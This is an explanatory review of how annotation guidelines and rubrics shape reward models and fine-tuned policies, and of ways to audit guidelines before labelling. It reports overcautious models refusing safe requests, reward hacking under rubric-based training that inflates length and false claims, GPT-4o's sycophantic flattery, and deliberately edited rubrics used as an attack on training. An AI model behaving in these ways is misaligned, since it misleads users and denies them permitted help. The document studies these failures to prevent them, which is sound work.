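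He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *AIR*, using AI raters. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's open model, score responses from 0 to 9 under six different prompts. They turned the scores into preference pairs, trained a smaller model on each set with direct preference optimization, and averaged its results on five benchmarks. The simplest prompt, which gave no guidance and asked for a score for one response at a time, produced the best model, averaging 43.45, while the most detailed prompt produced the worst, averaging 40.33.

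Most of that difference came from showing two responses side by side instead of one at a time, which lowered the average to 41.47 without any guidelines. There were two kinds of guidelines. The coarse one described bands of scores, such as 8 to 9 for an "exceptional response that excels in all aspects". The detailed one was a checklist of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the particular task.

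He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different AI rater and with different prompts for the responses. Across the three set-ups, adding the coarse guideline lowered the average in three comparisons and raised it in three, which looks like chance. Replacing it with the checklist lowered the average every time, by between 0.2 and 1.4 points. (Three of the printed averages don't match the benchmark scores beside them, so these comparisons use averages recalculated from the scores.)

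He and colleagues conclude that checklists restrict a capable judge. That may be true of these checklists, but the model that wrote them had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the judge that had to follow them. A careful human author might have written better questions. The coarse guideline contained almost nothing about what makes a response good. The benchmarks also measured general ability rather than agreement with a particular developer's standard, so a clause against white lies could succeed completely without changing the scores for coding and mathematics.

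*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that users can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged which of two responses was more engaging. To study disagreement between them, the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the labels. One version kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, another kept every label, including conflicting ones, and the third kept one randomly chosen label per pair.

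The choice hardly mattered. On test pairs with unanimous labels, reward models that scored one response at a time were right 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% of the time respectively, compared with 66.8% for a baseline not trained on these pairs. The improvement almost disappeared on test pairs with a single random label, where the baseline scored 59.0% and the trained models between 58.9% and 60.2%. Similarly, in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation with random mistakes, the model learned despite the noise, but noisy test labels hid how good it was.

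This suggests that most of the annotators' disagreement about engagement was close to random. It is weak evidence about faults in the guideline, because annotators who shared a misreading would have given unanimous labels in both training and testing. Some labels will also have been unanimous by chance, since three people guessing between two responses all agree a quarter of the time.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Raters | What they trained |
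|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Whether raters had guidance and tools | People | Reward model |
| *AIR* | The text of the scoring prompt | AI models | Policy, with no reward model |
| *CharacterFlywheel* | Which of the raters' labels to keep | People | Reward model |

Of the three, only *AIR* changes the text of the guideline while keeping the raters the same. Meta deliberately kept its guidelines consistent. Nie and colleagues credit this consistency for successive reward models learning from new batches of labels without losing accuracy on old ones, but they had no batches made under changed guidelines to compare with. They mention one revision, made after the characters began to overuse emojis. Meta adjusted both the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell, so either change could have been responsible.

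The largest effect of different instructions appears in Anthropic's dataset, where reward models trained on helpfulness labels preferred harmful responses 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for those trained on harmlessness labels. Even there, the two sets of labels covered different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Buyl and colleagues' finding that reward models largely reproduced human raters' priorities also fits the theory, but those raters had never seen the principles in question.

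A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups of raters the same pairs of responses, under guidelines that differ in a single clause, and train a reward model on each group's labels. If the clause added 2 to the log-odds of choosing the response it favours, half of the raters given the clause applied it, and the responses were otherwise equal, that group would choose the favoured response 69% of the time and the other group 50%. About 100 labels from each group would usually be enough to detect this difference. Training the reward models would take many more labels, because the models would also have to learn to recognise the feature that the clause rewards.

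## From reward model to fine-tuned behaviour

An unwanted bonus in a reward model does no harm until a developer trains a policy on the model's scores. Training can then turn a mild preference among raters into something the policy does almost every time. For example, raters may choose responses that end with an offer of help only slightly more often than not. But training rewards the policy for scoring well, not for matching that frequency, so adding the offer is worthwhile every time. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect.

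### How optimisation enlarges a bonus

The usual training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, the model that training started from. The policy that does best on this objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

When fine-tuning maximises reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the optimal policy is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the trained and reference policies' probabilities of giving response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward. A smaller β weakens the penalty and lets the policy move further from the reference. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula for direct preference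 optimization is a rearrangement of this one and uses the same symbols.

Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses end with an offer of further help, the reward model gives such responses a bonus of 0.80, and everything else is equal. The odds of an offer start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by exp(0.80/β). With β at 0.5 the multiplier is about 5, and the offer appears in about 35% of responses. With β at 0.1 the multiplier is about 2,981, and the offer appears in about 99.7%.

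Much smaller bonuses also have large effects when β is low:

| Labels favouring the feature | Learned bonus | Responses with the feature, β = 0.5 | Responses with the feature, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 14% | 45% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 20% | 87% |
| 69% | 0.80 | 35% | 99.7% |

The effect also depends on how often the reference policy produces the feature. If only one response in a million originally had it, the same 2,981-fold increase would leave it in about 0.3% of responses. A clause can therefore do a lot of damage if it rewards something the model already does fairly often, but almost none if the model never does it.

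Real training rarely reaches this optimum. The algorithm learns from a limited sample of responses, and developers often stop it early. They also combine several rewards. If the reward model supplied half the total reward and nothing else favoured the offer, the bonus would fall to 0.40, and with β at 0.1 the offer would appear in about 86% of responses. Imperfect training may be one reason Buyl and colleagues' fine-tuned models had such different priorities from the human raters.

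Training for too long causes what Lambert describes as over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses peaks and then declines. Unlike a model that has memorised its training examples, an over-optimised policy does get better at earning reward, but the reward only approximates the intended goal.

In its 2022 project, Anthropic tested whether a policy was exploiting the quirks of its reward model. It split its preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained the policy on the first model's scores and used the second model as a test. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. A developer can avoid the problem by stopping there, but this check would miss a faulty clause in the annotation guideline, because raters labelled both halves under the same guideline.

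### Developers who blame their own instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that its models sometimes behaved badly after RLHF, and that such behaviour "can arise when instructions to labelers were underspecified". A model might give advice on committing crimes, or it might refuse safe requests or hedge excessively when answering them. An early version of GPT-4, for example, declined to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. The report identifies underspecified instructions only as a possible cause, since OpenAI didn't quote the instructions or test the effect of changing them.

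Mu, Helyar and colleagues are more specific in a later OpenAI paper, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They write that annotators with underspecified instructions may fall back on personal biases, which can make a model overly cautious or judgemental. In one experiment, some annotators ranking responses about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. This is direct evidence of how an omission in the instructions affects labels, though the researchers don't report that a trained model recommended the hotline.

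They did trace another omission through to the policy's behaviour. Annotators had to collect four responses to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7. The instructions asked for a diverse set but didn't specify how many safe prompts should include a refusal among the bad responses. Only a third of them did, so the data contained three times as many refusals with high ratings as with low ones. The resulting reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, and the policy achieved a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation.

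To fix the data, the researchers replaced one of the poorer responses to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A second model trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything. Because changing the data changed the behaviour, this is much better evidence than a developer's opinion about what went wrong. It also shows that a guideline can cause a value error even when every rating is correct, since the gap was in the instructions for collecting responses, not for judging them. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set.

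Other accounts include more causes. In 2023, several chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert attributes the balance between safety and other abilities to training methods combined with the developers' guidelines for curating data, but adds that system prompts and other deployment settings also contributed.

### Putting the rules into the reward

OpenAI's remedy was to apply its safety rules more directly when training the policy. For GPT-4, it used a model with a human-written rubric to classify each response as a good refusal, a bad refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. The policy then received extra reward for the right type of response.

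Mu and colleagues developed this into rule-based rewards. They divided their policies into simple propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or criticises the user's values. A language model estimated the probability that each was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

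Most φ terms are the probability of one proposition, or of a class such as "ideal" that combines several, and each w is the weight on its φ. The researchers fitted the weights using about 6,700 prompts, each with four computer-generated responses ranked according to the rules. They needed human labels for only 518 responses, and they used those labels to improve the grader's instructions.

The comparison covers three large models. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a model can't score well by always refusing or always complying.

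| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards clearly reduced needless refusals compared with human labels, but they also reduced safety somewhat. The model trained with them scored only 1.3 points higher than the model without safety training, and each score had a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8.

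The comparison is weak evidence about wording, because the annotators who made the human safety labels also had detailed guidelines and had worked under similar instructions for months. The new method replaced the human raters, kept the safety rules out of the reward model and used different training examples, and any of these changes could have helped.

In one side experiment, a reward model trained on outdated safety data produced a policy that refused too often. Adding the current rules as a separate reward cut needless refusals by 10% and improved safety, without anyone relabelling the old data.

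Developers have since extended the idea in two ways. Many researchers now use scores from prompt-specific rubrics as the reward in fields such as medicine, science and safety. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Both methods leave out the human raters who might have ignored a bad clause.

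### Length as a test case

Long-winded answers are a common complaint about chatbots, and a clause that rewards thoroughness could cause them. But raters may simply like long answers, and the reference policy may have written at length already. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that contractors' beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories may have influenced InstructGPT. AI raters have biases as well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents an AI judge's score as

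judge's score = true reward + bias + noise,

where the bias includes a taste for verbosity and for flattery. This bias enters the reward in exactly the same way as a bonus from a faulty clause, so the policy's behaviour alone can't reveal which of them is responsible.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics in one set of runs, and a much more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, applied them in the other. Three leading models then checked the judges' decisions.

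All three checkers rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak judge had newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. For the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Switching to the strong judge also more than halved the decline in the overall quality of the medical answers. The judge's mistakes therefore explain a large part of the problem.

The rest seems to come from the rubrics. The three checkers preferred the strong judge's policy to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

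About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list what it should mention. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for correctness and omission fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

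A bias towards length in the checkers can't explain this result, because the same models preferred the original once the rubrics were removed. The case against the rubrics is still incomplete, though. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, never trained a policy on rubrics with the missing penalties added, and describe their evidence about the mechanism as correlational. In the comparison without rubrics, they also asked the checkers specifically about conciseness, which may have made the checkers judge long answers more harshly.

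*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in clinical consultations, where a policy trained on rubrics wrote four times as much as the untrained model. Two judges with no rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. But both preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing. An auditor therefore can't treat longer answers as a value error without checking what the developer wanted for that kind of task.

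The right repair depends on the type of fault. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes rubrics with loopholes, which need rewriting, from rubrics that don't cover a new kind of bad response, which need an extra constraint. Neither repair removes a judge's own bias. Combining several judges can reduce the biases specific to one of them, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that it doesn't remove the biases they share.

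### Sycophancy when the guideline is right

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their own interests. A guideline could encourage it with a clause that ranks supportiveness above accuracy, although the best-known case had a different cause.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user claimed to be "god" and a "prophet", the model responded with admiration. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

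OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

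The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy explicitly, so an auditor who read only the guideline would have found the right clause. But users who press a thumbs-up button aren't following a guideline, and some like being agreed with. Suppose the main reward subtracts 0.5 from a flattering response's score and the user ratings add 0.7. If 10% of the reference policy's responses are flattering and β is 0.1, training on the main reward alone would reduce that share to less than 0.1%. With both rewards, flattering responses get a net bonus of 0.2, and their share rises to 45%.

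These numbers are invented. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and hadn't published a test that removed one change at a time. Still, the explanation gives good reason not to infer from a model's bad behaviour that its annotation guidelines contain a bad clause.

OpenAI missed the problem before release partly because it had no specific test for sycophancy. Its broader tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But a small trial judged by user ratings was unlikely to expose a fault that came from optimising those ratings. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

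### Experiments that change only the text

Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge and kept the rubrics. To test the effect of guidelines, researchers have to change only the text and then compare the trained policies. Very few have done this, so the claim that ordinary guideline faults change a policy's behaviour is mostly inferred from the mathematics and from developers' accounts.

In the closest match, *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) had one model, Qwen3-14B, label pairs of responses under a standard rubric and again under an edited one, then trained policies on each set of labels with direct preference optimization. They had selected edits that worsened the model's choices on one set of prompts without reducing its accuracy on a benchmark. For helpfulness, the model's agreement with human labels barely changed on the benchmark (72.8% to 73.2%) but fell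 from 61.9% to 52.4% on the other prompts.

The edited rubrics also made the policies worse. In eight comparisons using Llama-3-8B, a separate AI judge preferred the policy trained under the edited rubric between 23.9% and 43.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In one case, the edited rubric favoured shorter responses, and the policy learned to give one-token answers even when the user needed a brief explanation. In another, the rubric treated not engaging as the safest choice, and the policy refused harmless requests.

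People and AI judges who compared the two rubrics without knowing which was which tended to prefer the edited one, so its faults were evidently hard to see in the text. But Ding and colleagues deliberately looked for harmful edits, so their results show how much damage wording can do rather than how much is typical. They also used small models and an AI rater, which may apply a rubric more consistently than people would.

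Other experiments change the text more drastically or measure something else. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used Constitutional AI to fine-tune three open models towards 11 personas, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones, and found clear changes in character. This shows that a developer can shape a policy through a written text, but a malevolent persona is a much larger change than one ambiguous clause, and the training also included the models' written reflections on themselves. *C3AI* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on the same conversations under either 58 or 15 principles, and found that the models followed specific prohibitions better than positively worded principles. *AIR*, by He and colleagues, varied the text of the scoring prompt but measured general ability instead of values.

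To look for the effects of unclear specifications in finished models, Anthropic researchers wrote scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values, drawing on a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in use. In many cases, models resolved the conflict differently. The researchers argue that unclear specifications make the training signal less clear. This is plausible, but models can also differ because of their original training data or other rewards.

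The results of even a well-controlled experiment would apply only to the models tested. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) found that different AI raters can produce different labels from the same constitution. A constitution's effect also depends on the model that receives it. In *MedConstBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical ethics, a constitution labelled "WHO" was the best choice for eight of ten models on a set of clinical dilemmas, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25. A developer who has tested a clause with one rater and one policy should test it again after replacing either.

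## Auditing the text before labelling begins

A developer can find many faults in a guideline before paying for any labels, using only the text, a sample of real prompts and a model to write two responses to each. Finding unclear clauses this way is faster and cheaper than discovering them by training a policy. The method works best for ambiguities, omissions and conflicts. A clause that is clear but wrong will pass most of these tests, so the auditor also has to compare each clause with the developer's declared purpose.

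### Taking the guideline apart

The audit starts by rewriting every clause as a condition and a preference. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with OpenAI's Model Spec, turning it into 405 rules. Each rule has a precondition for when it applies, a postcondition the response must satisfy, and an authority level that determines which rules it overrides. OpenAI had already attached codes to 279 passages, but the researchers had to add 126 more, so an auditor who relied on the existing codes would have missed almost a third of the rules.

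The evaluation instructions for InstructGPT show what rewriting can reveal. Their main trade-off becomes two rows:

| Condition | Preferred response | Terms to define |
|---|---|---|
| One response is more truthful and harmless, and the other is more helpful | The more truthful and harmless one | "Helpful" |
| The same, but the gap in helpfulness is large, the other gap is slight, and the subject isn't high-stakes | The more helpful one | "Much more", "slightly", "high-stakes" |

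Neither row applies if one response is more truthful but also more harmful. The exception also depends on three matters of degree. OpenAI gave examples of high-stakes subjects, but raters have to guess what counts as "slightly".

An auditor can find out which terms cause the most trouble by asking several people to apply them to the same cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures the ambiguity of a set of rules by the entropy of the verdicts that "reasonable interpreters" reach. If a share p of readers chooses one of two responses, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.47 when ten readers split nine to one, and 0.97 when they split six to four.

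Readers may also ignore a definition because they think they already know the word. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, check for this in codebooks, the guidelines that social scientists use to sort texts into categories. They replace the category names with codes such as "L001", keep the definitions, and see whether an AI annotator's accuracy changes. An auditor could similarly replace "helpful" with "quality A". If readers then choose differently, the word was influencing them in ways the definition didn't.

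### Conflicts and gaps

The 405 rules form 81,810 possible pairs, and in most of them the two rules concern unrelated matters. Xie and colleagues therefore sorted the rules into 32 groups by topic and authority level, and had a language model look for conflicts within each group. For each conflict it reported, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied and no response could satisfy both, and show that no exception or example elsewhere in the Model Spec resolved the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five, at a cost of $11.12 per confirmed conflict. OpenAI responded positively and began discussing the conflicts internally.

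In one example, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and return only the code. One rule is that the model should not change anything the user didn't ask it to change. Another is that code meant for use should typically run. For a preference guideline, the auditor would write one response that leaves the error and one that fixes it, then ask readers which clause decides between them. The wording would need attention even if some readers argued that "typically" already allows an exception here, because other careful readers could disagree.

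Nobody knows how many conflicts this search missed. It skipped conflicts between rules at different authority levels, on the grounds that the higher-level rule takes precedence, but that settles a conflict only if raters know each rule's level.

Gaps are easier to find with real prompts than by rereading the guideline. For each prompt in the sample, two readers working separately choose between the two responses and name the clause that decided their choice. They can also answer that no clause decides or that several clauses conflict, because a forced choice hides indifference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two values in the abstract, and the models did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

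People may be reluctant to say they don't know. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes an experiment in which fewer than 3% of labellers used a "don't know" option. Readers should therefore have to name the clause that supports their answer. If they feel sure of the answer but can't find a supporting clause, they have found a gap in the guidelines.

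A gap that affects 1% of prompts has a 13% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 200, and a 5% chance in a sample of 300. Rare subjects with serious consequences, such as self-harm, therefore need their own samples. The record also shows which clauses never determine the outcome, and those may be worth deleting.

Someone then has to settle each gap. *SAGE* (2026), a system that turns company guidelines into working materials, attaches a question to each gap and sends the question to the person responsible, whose answer may become a new rule. Tai and Li distinguish wording that an editor can clarify from cases that need a new criterion. An auditor can suggest a definition of "concise", but the developer has to decide whether a story should have a happy ending.

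### Patterns in the examples

Examples need a separate check because readers can copy features that the author never noticed, as Parmar and colleagues found with question wording. The auditor can list each response's length, format, topic and tone, whether it refuses, and how it ends, then compare the preferred responses with the rejected ones. If the preferred response is longer in all eight examples, the pattern is unlikely to be chance, which would produce it only once in 256 times. The simplest repair is to add a pair in which the shorter response is preferred.

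A guideline's examples can also be too narrow. Eckman and colleagues report that when a survey question gives only common examples, respondents tend to leave out less common items. A clause about dangerous advice that mentions only weapons and drugs could similarly lead raters to overlook a bad answer about mixing cleaning products.

### What readers understand

The people who wrote a guideline are poor judges of whether it is clear, because they know what they meant. Tai and Li give an example from a codebook for politicians' statements about European summits. Its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. Independent coders who later worked from the published text reached about 0.43. The independent coders may have been less skilled, but the original team had probably also settled some questions in discussion without writing down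 the answers.

Survey researchers have a standard method for finding such problems, the cognitive interview, in which a participant answers a question and then explains how they understood it and why they gave that answer. CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing* notes that US statistical agencies frequently test questions this way. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a guide from the University of Michigan, say the method can also test instructions. They recommend at least two rounds, so the second can test the revisions, and cite general guidance of 5 to 15 interviews per round. An interview should last about an hour.

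The interviewer would give a participant the preference guideline and a pair of responses, ask them to choose one, and then ask questions such as "What did you take 'harmful' to mean here?" and "Which part of the instructions did you use?" The answers could quickly reveal a consistent misreading of "helpful", which consistency checks miss.

Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn that participants in these interviews tend to think harder than people answering the real survey, and that the samples are too small for statistics. Interviews can therefore show that a misreading exists but not how common it is. They are also likely to underestimate how often raters skip the instructions altogether.

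### Asking workers to find the hard cases

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) introduces a cheaper method that needs no interviewer. Workers read the draft instructions, search the internet for cases that the instructions leave unclear, and give each case a short tag. The person who commissioned the work decides the right label for some of these cases and adds them to the instructions. Other workers then label the data.

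The researchers tried this with questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" When 15 workers searched independently, 60% of their cases were valid and 27% were likely to be useful. When another 15 could see what earlier workers had found, those figures rose to 93% and 33%. Some cases surprised the researchers. One worker submitted a picture of a chihuahua tagged "toy dog", which turned out to be an established name for small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

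They then tested the revised instructions on 40 images, using three questions with two intended meanings each. In one task, "dog" was meant to include similar animals such as wolves and foxes, because the labels would train a system to avoid animals. In another, "fake dog" meant an animal that people confuse with a dog. Nine workers labelled images under each version of the instructions.

| Added to the instructions | Average accuracy, six tasks | "Dog" includes wolves | "Fake dog" means a similar animal |
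|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 70.1% | 47.8% |
| Random examples | 78.1% | 66.4% | 59.0% |
| Ambiguous images | 85.8% | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| Tags for ambiguous cases | 89.3% | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Images and tags | 88.6% | 87.0% | 81.8% |

Ambiguous examples helped workers much more than random ones, and a few words naming the type of case worked at least as well as a picture. Workers also generalised to types of case that the examples didn't show. In the task that included wolves, accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% to 100% with ambiguous images, although none of those images showed a stuffed toy.

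These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the intended meanings and the clarifying cases, and the test images were full of the kinds of case that workers had found. A guideline for preference labels also has many more kinds of hard case than a question about dogs. Still, the table supports adding the disputed cases first and naming the rule that each one illustrates.

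When the same two tasks used random examples, most of the nine workers chose the wrong answer on the ambiguous images, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped.

### Stress tests with many models

Interviews and searches by workers cover at most a few hundred cases. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, 2025) used AI models to generate far more. They sampled 150,000 random pairs from the list of values that Claude models had expressed in use, and had three models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also produced versions in which the user clearly favours one side, since a neutral question is easier to answer safely. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had over 410,000 scenarios.

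Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favour). Disagreement on a scenario was the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value gave the larger figure.

Researchers tested whether disagreement among models pointed to faults in a specification. They had three AI judges read OpenAI's Model Spec and decide whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. By majority vote, all five models failed to comply clearly in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. If very different answers all break the rules, it may be that no answer can satisfy them. In one such case, refusing a risky request violated a principle of assuming good intentions, while answering it violated safety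 principles.

Disagreement also exposed places where the Model Spec was too coarse. Asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges rated all the answers compliant. That may be acceptable in a compliance check, but a preference rater would need another clause to choose between two permitted answers.

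The three judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, and any two judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, and another rejected it because leaving out established science made it unreliable. The Model Spec's requirement of factual accuracy didn't make clear whether omissions count. However, one judge objected to 48% of the answers and the other two to about 36%, so some of the disagreement probably came from one judge being stricter.

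A scenario on which models disagree gives an auditor a lead to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the text is faulty. Models from different companies follow different specifications, so a disagreement between Claude and a GPT model is weak evidence about either company's text. Xie and colleagues point out that even when all the models come from OpenAI, nobody outside the company knows which version of the Model Spec it used for each one. Difficult requests could also make models disagree and break rules, even under a perfectly clear specification.

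Agreement among models can also mislead an auditor. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec required them to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. An auditor who looked only for disagreement would have missed this case. To confirm a fault, the auditor has to return to the text and find the conflicting clauses or the term with two readings.

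### Testing an edit against a control

Repairing a clause doesn't guarantee better labels. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, had four AI models sort requirements from the EU AI Act and a US financial regulator's guidance into those a fixed procedure can check, such as keeping logs for 24 months, and those that need judgement, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. The models often disagreed, so Rhodes wrote a longer rubric with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples.

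With the longer rubric, the share of requirements on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% for the financial guidance. But the models had mostly learned to answer "judgement" when in doubt. On the 71 requirements where the longer rubric turned disagreement into unanimity, the unanimous answer was right only 57.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the majority vote under the original rubric and 74.6% for always answering "fixed procedure".

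Rhodes then replaced the eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones and changed nothing else. Accuracy on the newly unanimous requirements was 75.9%. Rhodes calls the benefit of a detailed rubric "a lottery over an authoring choice", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one swap. The two figures come from different sets of 71 and 58 requirements, with about 50 in common, so some of the gap may reflect which requirements each set contained. The "right" answers also came from another AI model. Even so, the swap changed which disputes the rubric settled, and an auditor who checked only whether the examples were correct would have approved both versions.

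Rhodes's experiment also shows that any edit will change some labels. Rewording the original rubric without changing its meaning left overall disagreement about the same, but individual models changed 6.6% to 16.3% of their answers. A developer who adds a clause and sees 10% of labels change therefore can't assume that the clause is responsible.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) included a control for this problem. An AI auditor checked short programs against written specifications and missed some faults, apparently because the specifications did not determine the right behaviour. For 32 of these programs, a model added one rule to the specification. The auditor then reread each program with the original specification, the clarified one, and a placebo version of the same length. It correctly diagnosed nine faults with the clarified version and none with either of the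 others.

The placebo makes it less likely that extra text alone produced the improvement. But the nine successes came from only five programming problems, and five results in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.0625). The placebo text may also have been relevant to the faults. The most useful detail for guideline writers is that the added rule completely contradicted the program's hidden tests in 23 of the 32 cases, and the auditor diagnosed none of those faults. The model that wrote the rules had seen which inputs failed but not the correct outputs, so it often resolved the ambiguity the wrong way.

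Another of Dong's experiments shows why a test should include cases that the edit isn't meant to affect. Adding one sentence to the auditor's rulebook, an instruction to look for behaviour the visible tests didn't cover, raised the share of faulty programs it flagged in eight readings from 30.0% to 60.9%, but also raised the share of correct programs flagged from 16.0% to 36.7%. A test on faulty programs alone would have shown only the improvement.

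A guideline edit needs the same kind of trial. The developer first decides the correct label for a set of pairs that nobody used to write the edit, only some of which the new clause covers. Randomly chosen groups of raters then label the pairs under the original guideline, the clarified guideline, or a control with irrelevant text of the same length. Tai and Li likewise tested their revisions on held-out documents and found that the revisions reduced the errors they were meant to fix. Some effects depended on which AI model annotated the documents, so a developer who uses both human and AI raters should test each separately.

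### Measuring the cost of length

Most of these repairs make a guideline longer, and a common objection is that raters won't read or remember a long one. Eckman and colleagues summarise survey research in which respondents tended not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they thought they already understood the concept. Respondents also took more shortcuts as surveys got longer. This evidence comes from questionnaires rather than guidelines, but Babarczy and Sampson overlooked obscure clauses even in a scheme they knew thoroughly. Comparing Rhodes's rubrics can't isolate the effect of length, because the longer one also contained different advice.

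The control group in the trial can show directly how much accuracy falls because the guidelines are longer. Suppose a new clause covers 10% of pairs and raises accuracy on them from 55% to 75%, but accuracy on the other 90% falls from 80% to 76%. Overall accuracy then drops from 77.5% to 75.9%, so the clause does more harm than good even though it works as intended on the pairs it covers. If accuracy on the other pairs also falls to 76% in the control group, length is the likely cause, and the developer should shorten the guidelines. If it stays at 80% in the control group, raters are probably applying the new clause where it doesn't belong, and the developer should narrow its condition.

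Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 76% takes about 1,700 labels per group, and more if each rater contributes many of them. That is too many to collect for every small edit, so a developer might test a batch of changes together and test them individually only if accuracy falls. The trial should also record how long raters take and whether they open the guideline, since a clause that nobody reads can't improve the labels.

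When length is a problem, the developer can delete clauses that never decided a pair in the sample, or show raters only the clauses relevant to the prompt. Tai and Li took the second approach for an AI annotator with a 12-category codebook, retrieving a few entries for each document. Retrieval may, however, leave out the clause that should have decided the case. Eckman and colleagues advise putting any necessary definition in the question itself, and note that the InstructGPT labelling screen kept some additional information behind links or pop-up text.

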